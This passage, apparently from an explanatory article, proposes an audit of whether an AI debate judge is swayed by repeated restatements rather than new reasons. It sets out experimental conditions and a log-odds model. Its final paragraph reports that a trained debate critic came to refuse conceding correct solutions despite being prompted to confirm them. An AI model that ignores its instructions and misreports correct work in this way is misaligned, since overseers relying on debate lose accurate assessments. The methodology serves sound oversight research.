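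To measure that, a developer could add sentences to existing debates and vary four things independently:

- **Content:** a restatement of an earlier claim, irrelevant filler or a new reason, all of equal length.
- **Number:** two or four added passages.
- **Side:** the correct side, the incorrect side or both.
- **Source:** one report for all the passages, or a separate report for each.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 versions of each debate, plus the original. With 200 questions and both speaking orders, the judge would give 14,800 verdicts. This is practical for a model, but a study with people would have to use fewer versions. The audit needs all these combinations because the correct response differs between them.

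| Added text | All from one report | From separate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | No change | Some movement towards the claim |
| Filler | No change | No change |
| New reason | Some movement | Usually more movement |

If the prompt also states how reliable the reports are and how their errors are related, the developer can calculate how much the reports should change the judge's estimate.

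Liu and colleagues' method of analysis could be extended to separate the effects. For the versions with one report, the developer would fit:

log odds of choosing side A = a + b₁ × restatements + b₂ × filler + b₃ × new reasons

Each quantity is the number of passages added to side A minus the number added to side B, and a is the judge's tendency to choose side A when nothing favours either side. The difference b₁ − b₂ measures the effect of repetition beyond that of length. If b₁ is 0.30 and b₂ is 0.10, each restatement added to side A raises the log-odds of the judge choosing that side by 0.20 more than a filler passage does. Four restatements would then give an undecided judge a 77% chance of choosing side A, while the same amount of filler would give it a 60% chance.

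The versions in which both sides repeat themselves test whether the bias cancels out. If it does, the judge should be as accurate as in the original debates. The developer should then run versions in which restatements replace existing arguments, as they would under a word limit, and versions in which the opponent points out the repetition. Asking the judge for a probability after each turn would also show whether a restatement changes that probability. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar measurement to check whether a debate settles on an answer.

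A developer who trains the debaters should repeat the audit during training, because their behaviour can change. In the 2026 experiments, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but it rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.
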